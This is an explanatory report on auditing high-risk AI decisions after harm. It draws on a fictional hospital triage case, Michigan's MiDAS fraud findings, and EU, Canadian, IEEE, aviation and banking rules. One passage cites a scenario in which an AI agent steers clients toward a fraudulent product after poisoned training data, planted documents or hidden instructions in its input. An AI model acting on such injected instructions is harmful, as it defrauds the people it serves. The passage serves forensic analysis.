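# Explainability requirements for high-risk AI: auditing a decision after harm

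## What an audit after harm has to find out

Explainability requirements are rules that oblige an organisation to account for the decisions its AI systems make. They matter most for high-risk systems, those whose errors can seriously damage a person's health, safety, rights or livelihood. A hospital may use one to rank patients by urgency, a bank to score loan applicants, and a public agency to decide who receives a benefit. Explainability is the extent to which a person can get a true and usable account of why a system produced a given output.

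The need for such an account is clearest after something has gone wrong. An after-harm audit investigates what an AI system did, why, and who is responsible. Usage varies, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "auditing" only for checks made before a system goes into use and calls the later investigation "AI forensics".

In August 2026, England's patient safety investigator, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), began a related investigation into software that listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes, according to HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026). The investigators want to learn how the software has contributed, or may contribute, to patient harm, and how people locally and nationally understand accountability for its safety, as HSSIB's *The use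 of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* sets out. They expect to report in summer 2027. They have also seen signs that the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents are still immature, so some harms may never reach an investigator.

### The organisations and the systems

Two kinds of organisation are usually involved in a decision, and the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, distinguishes between them. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer as one that uses the system in its own work. A company that sells a risk-scoring tool is a provider, and the hospital that buys the tool is a deployer. A hospital that builds a tool for its own wards is both. In the Act, "high-risk" covers only the categories that the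 Act lists, which include credit scoring and emergency patient triage in the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

How a system works determines what investigators can examine. A predictive model combines a fixed set of measurements in a formula whose numerical weights its developers fitted to past cases. It returns a number, such as the estimated probability that a patient will get worse, and other software compares that number with a threshold.

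A language model calculates how likely each possible next fragment of text is, given everything before it. It then picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The choice usually involves chance, so the same question can produce different answers.

An AI agent is usually a language model with software tools attached. The model writes an instruction, such as a database search or a purchase order, and a tool carries it out. The result goes back into the text from which the model produces its next step, so one early mistake can affect many later actions.

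### A fictional hospital case

This case and its numbers are fictional. At 03:12, a hospital's software uses a predictive model to score a patient's risk of deterioration. The model uses heart rate, breathing rate and blood lactate, a substance that builds up when the body's tissues get too little oxygen. The patient's heart rate is 118 beats per minute and their breathing rate is 24 breaths per minute, but the lactate result is missing. The software substitutes a normal value, 1.0, and the model returns a score of 0.30.

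The software alerts staff at 0.40, so no alert goes out. A nurse accepts the result at 03:14. The true lactate, 4.1, arrives at 03:40. The patient later comes to harm.

### Five questions

Researchers have divided up the investigator's task in different ways. Dehghantanha and Homayoun name three things to establish: what the system did, why it did it, and who or what is responsible. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, staged a mock accident with a wearable robot and had volunteers investigate it. Their questions were what happened, why it happened, and how to prevent the accident from happening again. So one list ends in responsibility and the other in prevention, and neither asks outright whether the machine caused the harm. *Towards AI Forensics* (2020) starts with exactly that. An after-harm audit has to cover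 all of this ground:

1. What did the system do?
2. Why did it do that?
3. Did its output cause the harm?
4. Was anyone at fault?
5. What must change?

What the system did is mostly a matter of fact. In the hospital case, the system returned 0.30 at 03:12, based on two measurements and one assumption, and raised no alert.

Why the system acted as it did is harder to settle, because one output can have many causes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI agent begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product. Someone may have tampered with the training data, planted a false entry among the documents the agent consults, or slipped hidden instructions into its input. The vendor may have updated the model, or the checks on transactions may have been weak. They also stress that a model working exactly as its makers intended can still produce a harmful output, a possibility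 that an investigator looking for an attacker could miss.

The hospital case may be of that kind. The software may have filled in the missing test result as its specification required, and the model may have calculated the score correctly. The low score would then result from somebody's decision, months or years earlier, to treat a missing test as a normal one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) similarly traces incidents to design choices, the circumstances of use and the mental demands of the task.

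Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, point out that a wrong output need not hurt anyone, since staff may catch the error before it reaches the patient, and that a correct recommendation can do damage if it sends a clinic more referrals than it can handle. They follow the causal path from software to patient in five stages: a weakness in the data or design, the model's behaviour, the response of staff, a change in care, and finally harm.

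Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite two studies from Kenya. In 16 primary-care clinics, reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 consultations, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. Yet a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious adverse event that the researchers judged related to the tool. These results describe groups, so they don't show whether a particular recommendation hurt a particular patient, which is what an audit has to decide. Incident reports are not much help either. Of 266 reports about medical devices with machine learning, 16% described actual harm, but Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that such reports rarely separate the AI's part from that of the hardware, the data transfer or the user.

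For the hospital, causation depends on whether the true lactate would have raised the score to 0.40, whether an alert would have brought treatment sooner, and whether sooner treatment would have prevented the harm. If the answer to any of these is no, the filled-in value did not cause the harm by this route, however poor a design choice it was. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to death or serious harm to health, so a score that hurts a patient only because a nurse relied on it can still count.

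After establishing what went wrong, an audit has to determine who was responsible. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* warns that "a harmful output does not by itself identify the responsible actor" and asks reviewers to establish first what information people had, which controls they could use and what safeguards the organisation had put in place. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* distinguishes legal liability, the clinician's duty to review and act on outputs, the hospital's duties when it buys and monitors a system, and the vendor's duties over accuracy, updates and transparency. For example, a nurse may have done everything that the training and the screen allowed, while the hospital had never checked how the software handles missing tests.

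Some investigators deliberately separate the question of what must change from the question of blame. HSSIB's *How we investigate* explains that the body does not apportion blame or decide civil or criminal liability. It makes safety recommendations to national organisations but cannot enforce them. Courts cannot usually admit its reports as evidence, so a family seeking compensation would have to prove fault with other evidence. The separation makes sense because a defect can need fixing even when nobody has breached a duty. For example, marking filled-in values clearly on the screen would be worth doing regardless of who was at fault at 03:14.

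### Record, reconstruction, replay and explanation

Investigators work with records, event logs and audit trails, which are easy to confuse. A record is anything a person or machine set down at the time. An event log is a type of record, made up of the time-stamped entries a system writes automatically as it runs. An audit trail is the whole body of records from which someone can reconstruct a decision, including the event log and records of human actions and system versions.

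A reconstruction is an account, drawn from records, of what happened, in what order and on what inputs. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on AI agents that trade and proposes a simple test of whether the records are good enough. A reviewer should be able to use them alone to reconstruct a single decision, including its inputs, the material the agent looked up, the tools it used, its output and any human intervention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets the same requirement for agents in general, as a principle it calls auditability.

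In a replay, the investigator reruns the same system version on the recorded inputs and state. Some engineers use the word differently. The software in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) "replays" an agent's run using the model's stored responses, without calling the model again. This is a form of reconstruction because it rebuilds what happened, but it cannot show whether the model would respond the same way again.

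An explanation is an account of why the system produced its output. Investigators can get some way without one:

- From a record, they can learn that the lactate field held 1.0 at 03:12 and that the software, not the laboratory, had put it there.
- From a reconstruction, they can learn that the true lactate arrived 26 minutes after the nurse accepted the score, so the nurse could not have compared the two.
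- From a replay, they can learn whether the same version returns 0.30 again when it gets the same three values.

They still need an explanation of how much the filled-in lactate value lowered the score and what in the model's design and training gave lactate its weight.

A system can be good at explaining itself and still keep no usable record. IEEE P7001, an engineering standard on transparency, requires a "black box" recorder for incident investigators. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) leaves the recorder out because a system can provide explanations without one. Both positions are reasonable for their purposes, but a hospital that bought software on its explainability score alone could find, after a death, that it had no usable record to investigate. An AI agent's own statement of its reasons cannot replace that record, and Ren and colleagues class such statements as claims to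 test.

### An explanation fit for an investigator

Many explanations can fit any one decision, but only one of them matches the process that produced it. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) argue that when a service robot does something unexpected and its user asks why, the best answer may be one that the user readily understands and accepts, even if it is not strictly true, as long as it plausibly accounts for what the robot does. A forensic investigator, however, needs the true reason. An explanation is called faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, while a merely plausible one may have little to do with it. Sheh and Monteath warn that the recipient may be unable to tell which kind of explanation they have been given.

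Specialist investigators have the time and motive to work through a technical account that would be useless on a hospital ward at night. But even they couldn't use a printout of every number inside a neural network for any serious problem, though it would be faithful in a sense. Investigators may also need to trace an error further back than a user would. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, to take Sheh and Monteath's example, it is useful to know which features of the image caused the error, but more useful to know what in the training produced it, since that may show where the system will make the same mistake again.

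People affected by a decision are in a different position from both the robot user and the investigator. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, groups them with users and treats transparency for experts separately. That grouping is sensible for language and level of detail, but it doesn't justify giving a bereaved family the kind of answer a robot user gets, which is easy to accept and possibly false. The family needs the investigator's finding in plain words.

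### What the case leaves open

The hospital has to find out whether the screen showed the nurse that the lactate value was an assumption, and whether the nurse had the time and authority to question the score. It also has to find out who chose 0.40 as the alert level. At 03:40, a lactate result of 4.1 came in for a patient whom the software had scored on a value of 1.0, and the hospital has to find out whether anything prompted a new score and whether anyone looked at the result.

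The audit has to find out from the vendor why the software filled in a normal value instead of withholding the score. It also has to establish whether the developers had tested the model on patients with missing lactate results and whether they had told the hospital what they found. The vendor should also be able to say which version was running that night.

The family will want to know whether the patient would have been treated sooner and avoided harm if the software had waited for the real result. If so, they will also want to know who is responsible.

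## Why a bad outcome may call for an explanation

A bad outcome does not by itself show that a person or a system made a mistake. Suppose the model in the fictional hospital case is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often patients deteriorate. About 30 of every 100 patients who score 0.30 will deteriorate, and the software will send no alert for any of them because the alert level is 0.40. A hospital may reasonably accept this because a lower alert level would bring more false alarms. A patient who scores 0.30 and comes to harm may be one of those 30.

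In the fictional case, the score used a lactate value that nobody had measured, so the harm to the patient may not have been just bad luck. Harm can also follow a sound score, and only an account of how the system reached the score can distinguish the two cases. If a patient with a filled-in lactate value recovers, the problem is harder to notice because nobody has much reason to look at the score.

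### What an explanation adds to the record

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) propose that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in the decision were, whether changing a particular factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases were decided differently. After a harm, investigators need such answers to find fault, establish causation, make repairs and hear appeals.

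Fault depends partly on whether somebody should have prevented the decision from being made the way it was. In the hospital case, an explanation could show that the filled-in lactate value kept the score low. That would direct attention to whoever wrote or approved the rule for missing tests. If the value made almost no difference, the rule might still be bad, but it would not have caused the missing alert.

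For systems that act over time, such as self-driving cars, investigators also need to know what else the system could have done. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes two measures, neither of which requires believing that the car has a mind. Agency is how much the car's actions could have changed the chance of a collision. The "intention quotient" is how close its driving came to making the collision as likely as possible. A car with no way of avoiding a pedestrian has little agency, however bad the result.

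The record shows the order of events, but this doesn't establish causation, because one event can follow another without depending on it. An explanation can show whether the true lactate value would have triggered an alert, but not whether an earlier alert would have saved the patient, which is a medical question.

To repair the system, the hospital needs to know which other cases share the fault, but the record of one night is consistent with two different faults. If the filled-in value kept the score down, every patient with a missing lactate test is at risk, and the hospital can search for them. If the model gives lactate too little weight, patients with complete results are at risk too, and changing the rule for missing tests will not help much.

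People who appeal a decision need to know what they are arguing against. A rejected loan applicant who can see the record can correct a wrong income figure. But as Buijsman (2026) points out in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, people can agree on all the facts and still dispute the reasoning. An applicant can't argue that the bank gave too much weight to a short gap in employment without knowing that the gap counted.

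### When people have to explain themselves

Nobody explains every decision, because explanations take time. A doctor who justified each diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. Doshi-Velez and Kortz, writing for a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, looked at when society expects a human decision-maker to give reasons. They found three conditions:

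1. The decision affected someone other than the person who made it.
2. It would be useful to know whether the decision was wrong, for example because somebody could compensate the victim or decide better next time.
3. There is some reason to suspect an error, such as an unreliable input, a result that makes no sense, or a decision-maker with something to gain.

These are matters of degree. Weaker evidence of error may be enough if the injury is serious and a remedy is available. A strong suspicion of error can justify asking for an explanation even when the harm is minor. The law also makes exceptions for other reasons. In the United States, a judge must explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can make a jury explain why it believed a witness.

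Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that AI systems should, for now, be able to give an explanation wherever the law would require one from a human. Otherwise organisations could avoid their duties by handing decisions to software. Most of the reasons for requiring an explanation from a human also apply to AI. A triage score affects the patient, and knowing that it was wrong may be even more useful than knowing that one doctor was wrong, since the same software may repeat the error in thousands of cases.

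Requiring a reason to suspect an error is more troublesome. A patient can often see that a doctor was distracted or never ordered a test, but the family in the hospital case cannot see that the software replaced a missing result. If they had to show a likely error before anyone would open the records, they would probably fail, even though the records contain the kind of unreliable input that justifies asking for an explanation. For AI, then, a serious harm should be enough to get the records examined, and their contents can determine how much further explanation is worth producing.

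Doctors can usually give reasons for a decision months later, though their memories may be unreliable. But an AI system can support a later explanation only if its designers arranged to keep the necessary information, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues note. Somebody therefore has to weigh the burden of providing explanations before anyone knows which decision will go wrong.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

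All three conditions held in Michigan in 2013, when the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. The federal court opinion *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* describes the procedure. MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with what employers said they had paid. When the two didn't match, it issued a questionnaire, which claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper. If they missed the deadline, the software recorded that they had intentionally misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even when the claimant said the mistake was innocent.

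The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. If people didn't pay, it took their tax refunds and part of their wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named plaintiff in the case, faced a penalty of $28,380 on top of repaying $7,095 in benefits.

The accusations were opaque because of the agency's procedure, not because of machine learning. The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", branching rules that the agency controlled, so a programmer could have traced the path that led to any one accusation. But the notices explained only why the agency thought it had overpaid someone, not why it thought the person had lied. In April 2016, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), state auditors found that the agency needed to do better at telling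 people why it was accusing them.

MiDAS issued fraud findings without human involvement for about 22 months, from October 2013 to August 2015. The state later reviewed the fraud cases from that period, which involved 49,910 people, and Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for findings that nobody had appealed:

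| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The better-known 93% error rate comes from an earlier, smaller review, in which the state rejected 20,965 of 22,427 fraud findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). All of these rates concern the finding of fraud. In most of the cases reversed in the final review, the state concluded that people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat.

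The court found nothing in MiDAS's programming that could determine whether someone had intended to mislead. An accurate explanation of many accusations would therefore have been something like "you did not answer our questionnaire within ten days", which any reader could have seen was no evidence of a lie.

An explanation would also have exposed an error in the arithmetic. By May 2017, the agency had reversed 6,872 findings in cases with some staff involvement. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that in 72% of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight, averaging would assign $500 to every week and make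 eight truthful claims look false. If the notice had included the words "we assumed you earned $500 in this week", the claimant would have known what to disprove.

The existing records could not explain why a finding was fraud. In the case of another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, the word "batch" appeared beside the steps of the decision, a sign that the computer had carried them out. The steps took a few seconds, outside office hours. These records show that no person weighed the evidence. Mendyk accepted that she had reported her wages wrongly, said it was a mistake, and later signed a settlement admitting fraud.

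Human involvement did not guarantee a better reason either. Staff who made findings themselves used the same logic trees, which may help explain why reviewers reversed so many of those cases too.

Explanations would have had limits. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes notices sent to wrong addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped checking, so most learned of the accusation only after the deadline to appeal had passed. A better-written notice would not have helped them. Those who did appeal revealed some of the faults early. In April 2014, according to Government Technology, a judge blamed one fraud finding on a "glitch" in MiDAS. This gave the agency a reason that could have guided repairs, but it did not act in time, and the automated findings continued for another 16 months.

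An explanation of each decision would not have settled who was at fault either. A consulting company had recommended spreading earnings over time when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures. A software company programmed the rules, and the agency had the final say. The consultants had also recommended that an examiner review the computer's proposed decisions and that the questionnaire make clear that a response was required. The agency's new form did not warn people that failing to respond would lead to a finding of fraud. To assign blame, investigators needed this history as well as the rule that produced each accusation.

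### Whether accuracy is enough

Some philosophers think that demands for explanation are misplaced. Buijsman sets out Alex John London's 2019 argument for this view, which draws on medicine. Doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Evidence that these drugs helped patients justified prescribing them. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they relied on a mistaken theory of how the disease spread.

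The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose an opaque model misses 20 of every 1,000 serious cases, and a model that doctors can follow misses 30. Choosing the second model for its explanations would leave ten more of every 1,000 serious cases undiagnosed, and it would be hard to argue that those patients had gained something.

This is a strong argument about which system a hospital should buy, but it helps much less with a question about a particular patient. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that statistics on a system's overall performance cannot establish blame or innocence for a single decision, and a model that misses only 20 cases in 1,000 still misses 20 people. A hospital can be right to use an opaque model and still have to account for what happened at 03:12. Similarly, when a patient on lithium dies, nobody needs a full theory of the drug to ask about the dose, the blood tests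 and the other medicines.

Buijsman also challenges the argument on its own terms, because an accurate system doesn't always lead to accurate decisions. In one experiment he cites, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time. They scored 53.9%, against 55.5% for a control group without the AI, mainly because they stuck to their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In another, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. Reasons might help people decide when to trust a system, and they help others correct its mistakes later.

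Buijsman admits that the evidence for that is thin. Showing people which inputs mattered, or what would have changed the output, has generally improved their decisions little or not at all, although explanations designed for the particular task did better in a few studies. He accepts that if an opaque system still produces better results after accounting for the difficulties of human use and later correction, outcomes give no reason to object to it. He proposes giving such systems a supporting role in which the human can explain the final decision without having to explain the AI.

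Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues raised a related objection in 2021, calling current methods for explaining individual medical predictions a "false hope" and recommending thorough testing instead. These methods have real technical limits, which is a good reason not to accept whatever explanation a tool produces, but investigators still need to find out what happened. An investigator has more time than a doctor on a ward and can check an explanation against records and reruns. If the explanation fails that check, the investigator can only report that the reason remains unknown, which may matter when deciding whether to keep using the system.

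Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, also criticizes a general duty to explain AI. He argues that the need for reasons comes from the decision and the harm it might do, whatever kind of system makes it, and that requiring explanations from every AI would rule out useful low-risk applications. The "catch" is that an explanation is useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable. If they know that, he argues, they could write those considerations into ordinary software and would not need machine learning.

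The point about decisions seems right, and it is supported by the Michigan case, where ordinary software with written rules harmed tens of thousands of people who were owed reasons. The catch is less convincing after a harm, because spotting a bad reason is usually much easier than listing all the good ones. An investigator can recognise that silence does not prove fraud, or that a missing test is not a normal result, without being able to list everything a good decision should consider.

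### Compensation without an explanation

The victim may not need to know why a decision was made. Under strict liability, a person or company that causes an injury must pay for it even if they took reasonable care. Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite American product law, which lets someone hurt by a poor design recover damages without asking how the manufacturer chose it. The EU's new product liability directive also covers software.

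This could be much better for victims. A family would not have to pay experts to argue about how a model works internally, and could get help sooner. The company, which knows the product best, would also have a financial reason to find and fix the fault without being ordered to.

But someone still has to show that the product caused the injury. In the hospital case, that depends on whether the true lactate value would have produced an alert. Paying compensation also doesn't identify the fault. A vendor might find it cheaper to pay for occasional deaths than to investigate them, and even a conscientious vendor might repair the wrong part.

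In Michigan, refunds returned the money the agency had taken but did not explain what had gone wrong. The state undertook to refund more than $20.8 million, and in February 2019 it was still looking for about 500 people it owed money, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). The review of individual cases identified the averaging of wages as a cause. Refunds also could not resolve the accusation of fraud, and Gilman reports that people struggled to find work because a fraud finding appeared in background checks.

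### Proof that the system followed the rules

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) describes a requirement between full explanation and none, called procedural regularity. The organisation should be able to prove that it applied the same announced rules to everyone and did not choose them after seeing who would benefit.

Cryptography can provide this without making the rules public. Before it decides any cases, the organisation publishes a commitment, a string of characters that hides the rules but prevents the organisation from swapping them for others later. After each decision, the organisation produces a mathematical proof that these rules, applied to that person's data, gave that result. An outsider can check the proof without seeing the rules or the data.

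Proof that the same rule was applied to everyone sometimes matters more than insight into a model. Nobody can explain why a fair lottery picked one ticket over another, or needs to, but a losing entrant wants to know whether the organisers rigged it. Similarly, a loan applicant may suspect that the bank applied a different rule to friends of the manager. An account of which factors mattered could look reasonable and still conceal the switch, while requiring such proof would expose it.

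In the hospital case, such a proof could show that the approved version of the model was running and that the alert level was 0.40 that night, which would rule out tampering and an unannounced update. It would not show whether 1.0 was a sensible substitute for a missing test. In Michigan, a proof could have confirmed that MiDAS applied the agency's rule on unanswered questionnaires correctly and to everyone. The people accused of fraud would still have had to see the rule to object that failing to answer a questionnaire is not fraud.

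## How the required explanation grows with risk

Most regulators require more explanation as risk rises, but they measure risk differently. Canada's federal government scores each system with a questionnaire, while the EU lists the uses it considers dangerous. Europe's aviation regulator looks at how much authority the machine has, and US bank supervisors look at how much a bank depends on a model. A system can therefore rank high on one measure and low on another.

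### Canada's score and four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to software that makes or supports a federal administrative decision, such as whether to grant a benefit or a permit. It covers about 97 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive applies even to software that only recommends a decision or is built from ordinary written rules, as long as it assists or replaces human judgement. It does not apply to a program that only checks whether an applicant is 18 if the regulation sets that age limit.

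The department first completes a questionnaire at the start of the design phase, and again before the system goes into use. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes 65 questions about risk, which carry these points:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
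| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The impact questions cover effects on rights, health, income and similar interests, how long those effects last, and whether they are reversible. The algorithm questions include whether the system can produce an explanation of how it arrives at its outputs.

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department is doing to reduce the risks. If it earns at least 80% of those points (62 or more), it takes 15% off its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV above that.

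The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, after its fourth review, to make systems more transparent and senior officials more accountable, among other aims, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The proposed wording, in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), gives these duties for each level:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
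|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | General account, published | General account, plus individual reasons | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Outside experts | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | Human must decide | Human must decide |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

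The adopted directive differs from this proposal. Current government guidance cites different section numbers, so some details may have changed. The basic division between a published account and individual reasons already appears in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

Under the proposal, the published account describes the system's role in the decision, the data it uses and their sources, the criteria it applies, and the results of any audits. Clients receive the individual reasons whenever a decision refuses a benefit or service or involves a regulatory action. These reasons must identify the main factors behind the output, for instance by setting out the decision tree or the weights of certain factors, and describe how officers used the output.

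The directive has four levels of risk but only two of explanation. A person facing an irreversible Level IV decision is entitled to the same kind of reasons as someone facing a moderate, short-term Level II decision. Above Level II, the additional protection comes from people who check the system or make the decision themselves. This is defensible, since a refused applicant needs to know the real reasons at any level.

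The boundary between Levels I and II therefore matters most for explanation, and a department can cross it by promising good safeguards. For example, a system that scores 48 of the 169 risk points (28%) is at Level II. If the department has earned the deduction, the score falls to 40.8 points (24%) and the system drops to Level I. The safeguards that earn the deduction can include audit trails and system-generated reasons, yet at Level I the proposal no longer requires the department to give each refused client individual reasons. Other laws may still require them.

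The weights can also produce odd results. A system with the maximum points for both impact and decision, and none elsewhere, would score 60 points, or 36%, and fall in Level II. This is unlikely in practice because systems with severe effects usually use sensitive data too, which adds points. But the data questions carry slightly more weight than the harm itself.

### Levels written for accident investigators

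The engineering standard IEEE 7001-2021 has a scale for transparency, not for risk. It distinguishes five groups of people, including users, accident investigators and lawyers, and gives each group a separate scale from 0 to 5. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, described the draft and summarised its levels for investigators as they would apply to a robot:

- **Level 0:** nothing.
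- **Level 1:** a device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for later playback.
- **Level 2:** a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements.
- **Level 3:** the same log in an open or industry-standard format, with the robot's high-level decisions added.
- **Level 4:** the reasons for those decisions as well.
- **Level 5:** tools that help investigators visualise the log.

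Each level includes the ones below it. On the users' scale, by contrast, a manufacturer can choose among the levels, which range from a manual to a robot that can answer "why did you just do that?" and "what would you do if...?"

If the hospital's software met an equivalent of Level 2, investigators would have the three input values and the score of 0.30. Level 3 would add the decision not to send an alert, and Level 4 the reason for it. But the reason might read "score below 0.40", which is true but leaves out the filled-in lactate value. Whether Level 4 would help depends on how far back the recorded reasons go. The drafters disagreed about whether a plain log was enough or whether it needed context, because a system that adds context also interprets events and may introduce errors.

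The standard leaves the choice of level to a separate assessment of ethical risk. Winfield and colleagues give two fictional examples. A talking teddy bear reaches Level 2 for investigators once its makers add a data log, and a hospital vacuum cleaner needs Level 3 but not Level 4 because it has few behaviours and doesn't learn. A system can comply by reaching Level 1 for just one group, so a buyer who knows only that a product complies with IEEE 7001 knows almost nothing about what investigators will be able to find.

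### The EU's single high-risk category

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems largely by their use, not by a score. It bans a few uses, regulates high-risk ones closely, and for some others, such as chatbots, mainly requires organisations to tell people they are dealing with AI. Most other uses carry few duties or none.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an independent safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. Or it may have a use on the Act's list, which covers eight areas:

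1. biometrics, such as face recognition
2. critical infrastructure
3. education
4. employment
5. essential services, including public benefits and credit
6. law enforcement
7. migration and border control
8. courts and democratic processes

Article 6(3) exempts some systems on that list if they pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must do one of four limited things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a human has already finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human review, or prepare material for someone else's assessment. Software that sorts scanned benefit applications by document type would probably qualify. The exemption never covers software that profiles people by using personal data to evaluate things such as their health or finances.

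The provider makes this judgement about its own product and must document it. If it wrongly decides that the system is exempt, the system may reach users without the records and instructions that an investigator will need to audit a decision after harm.

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include, where applicable, information that helps to explain outputs. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, which includes interpreting the output correctly, staying alert to the risk of trusting it too much, and overriding it. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting, so they vary somewhat even among high-risk systems. Neither article names an explanation method, and automatic logs are covered by separate rules.

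A provider could try to comply with a model simple enough to follow, a display of the factors behind each score, or clear instructions about what a score of 0.30 means and when not to rely on it. This freedom is useful because explanation methods change quickly, and a law that named one might force hospitals to use it after researchers had found it unreliable. But the freedom also leaves room for dispute. In the hospital case, the vendor could argue that a calibrated score with a good manual was interpretable. The hospital could reply that nobody can interpret a score correctly without knowing that the software made up one of the inputs. The hospital seems to have the better argument, though the wording of the Act doesn't settle the matter.

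Articles 13 and 14 also serve the organisation that uses the system, not the person the system harms. Another part of the Act covers an affected person's right to an explanation.

Under the amendments of July 2026, these duties take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the list and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. If a hospital investigates a death before the duties apply, it will have to rely on its contract with the vendor, medical device law and whatever records it has chosen to keep.

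### Authority in aviation and importance in banking

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) starts from the division of work between person and machine. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning proposes three levels, each divided in two:

- **Level 1, assistance:** the system helps a person to gather and analyse information (1A) or to choose what to do (1B).
- **Level 2, teamwork:** the system carries out tasks under a person's direction (2A), or decides and acts while a person supervises and can take over (2B).
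- **Level 3, advanced automation:** the system decides and acts with people intervening only in limited circumstances (3A), or with no human supervision (3B).

At Level 1A, ordinary rules for designing cockpit displays cover most of what is needed. From Level 1B upwards, EASA's proposals call for explanations during operation, at a time and level of detail that the crew can use. At Level 2B, the system should also be able to propose a better plan and justify it when the person's plan looks poor. The detailed guidance stops at Level 2. How much evidence the developer must supply depends on the severity of a possible failure as well as on the system's authority.

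Requiring more explanation from systems with more authority makes sense for a pilot, who needs to know more about a system that is about to act than about one that displays a map. It works less well for deciding what investigators need, because a system that only advises can still cause a disaster if people nearly always follow its advice.

The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, scales scrutiny with a model's "materiality", meaning its importance to the bank. The guidance, issued jointly with two other agencies, sets no numbered levels. Materiality depends on the model's exposure, which a bank can measure by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects, and on its purpose. A model that helps the bank meet regulatory requirements, for example, counts as riskier. The bank may need only to list an unimportant model, monitor its performance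 and notice if it becomes more important. The guidance recommends more rigorous testing and oversight for important models.

Explanation plays a modest part in this guidance. Reviewers checking whether a model's design is sound may find it more practical to use interpretability measures or compare the model with others than to examine the theory behind it. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it isn't binding, even for them. Supervisors won't criticize a bank simply for departing from it, although the bank can still face action for breaking the law or for unsafe practices.

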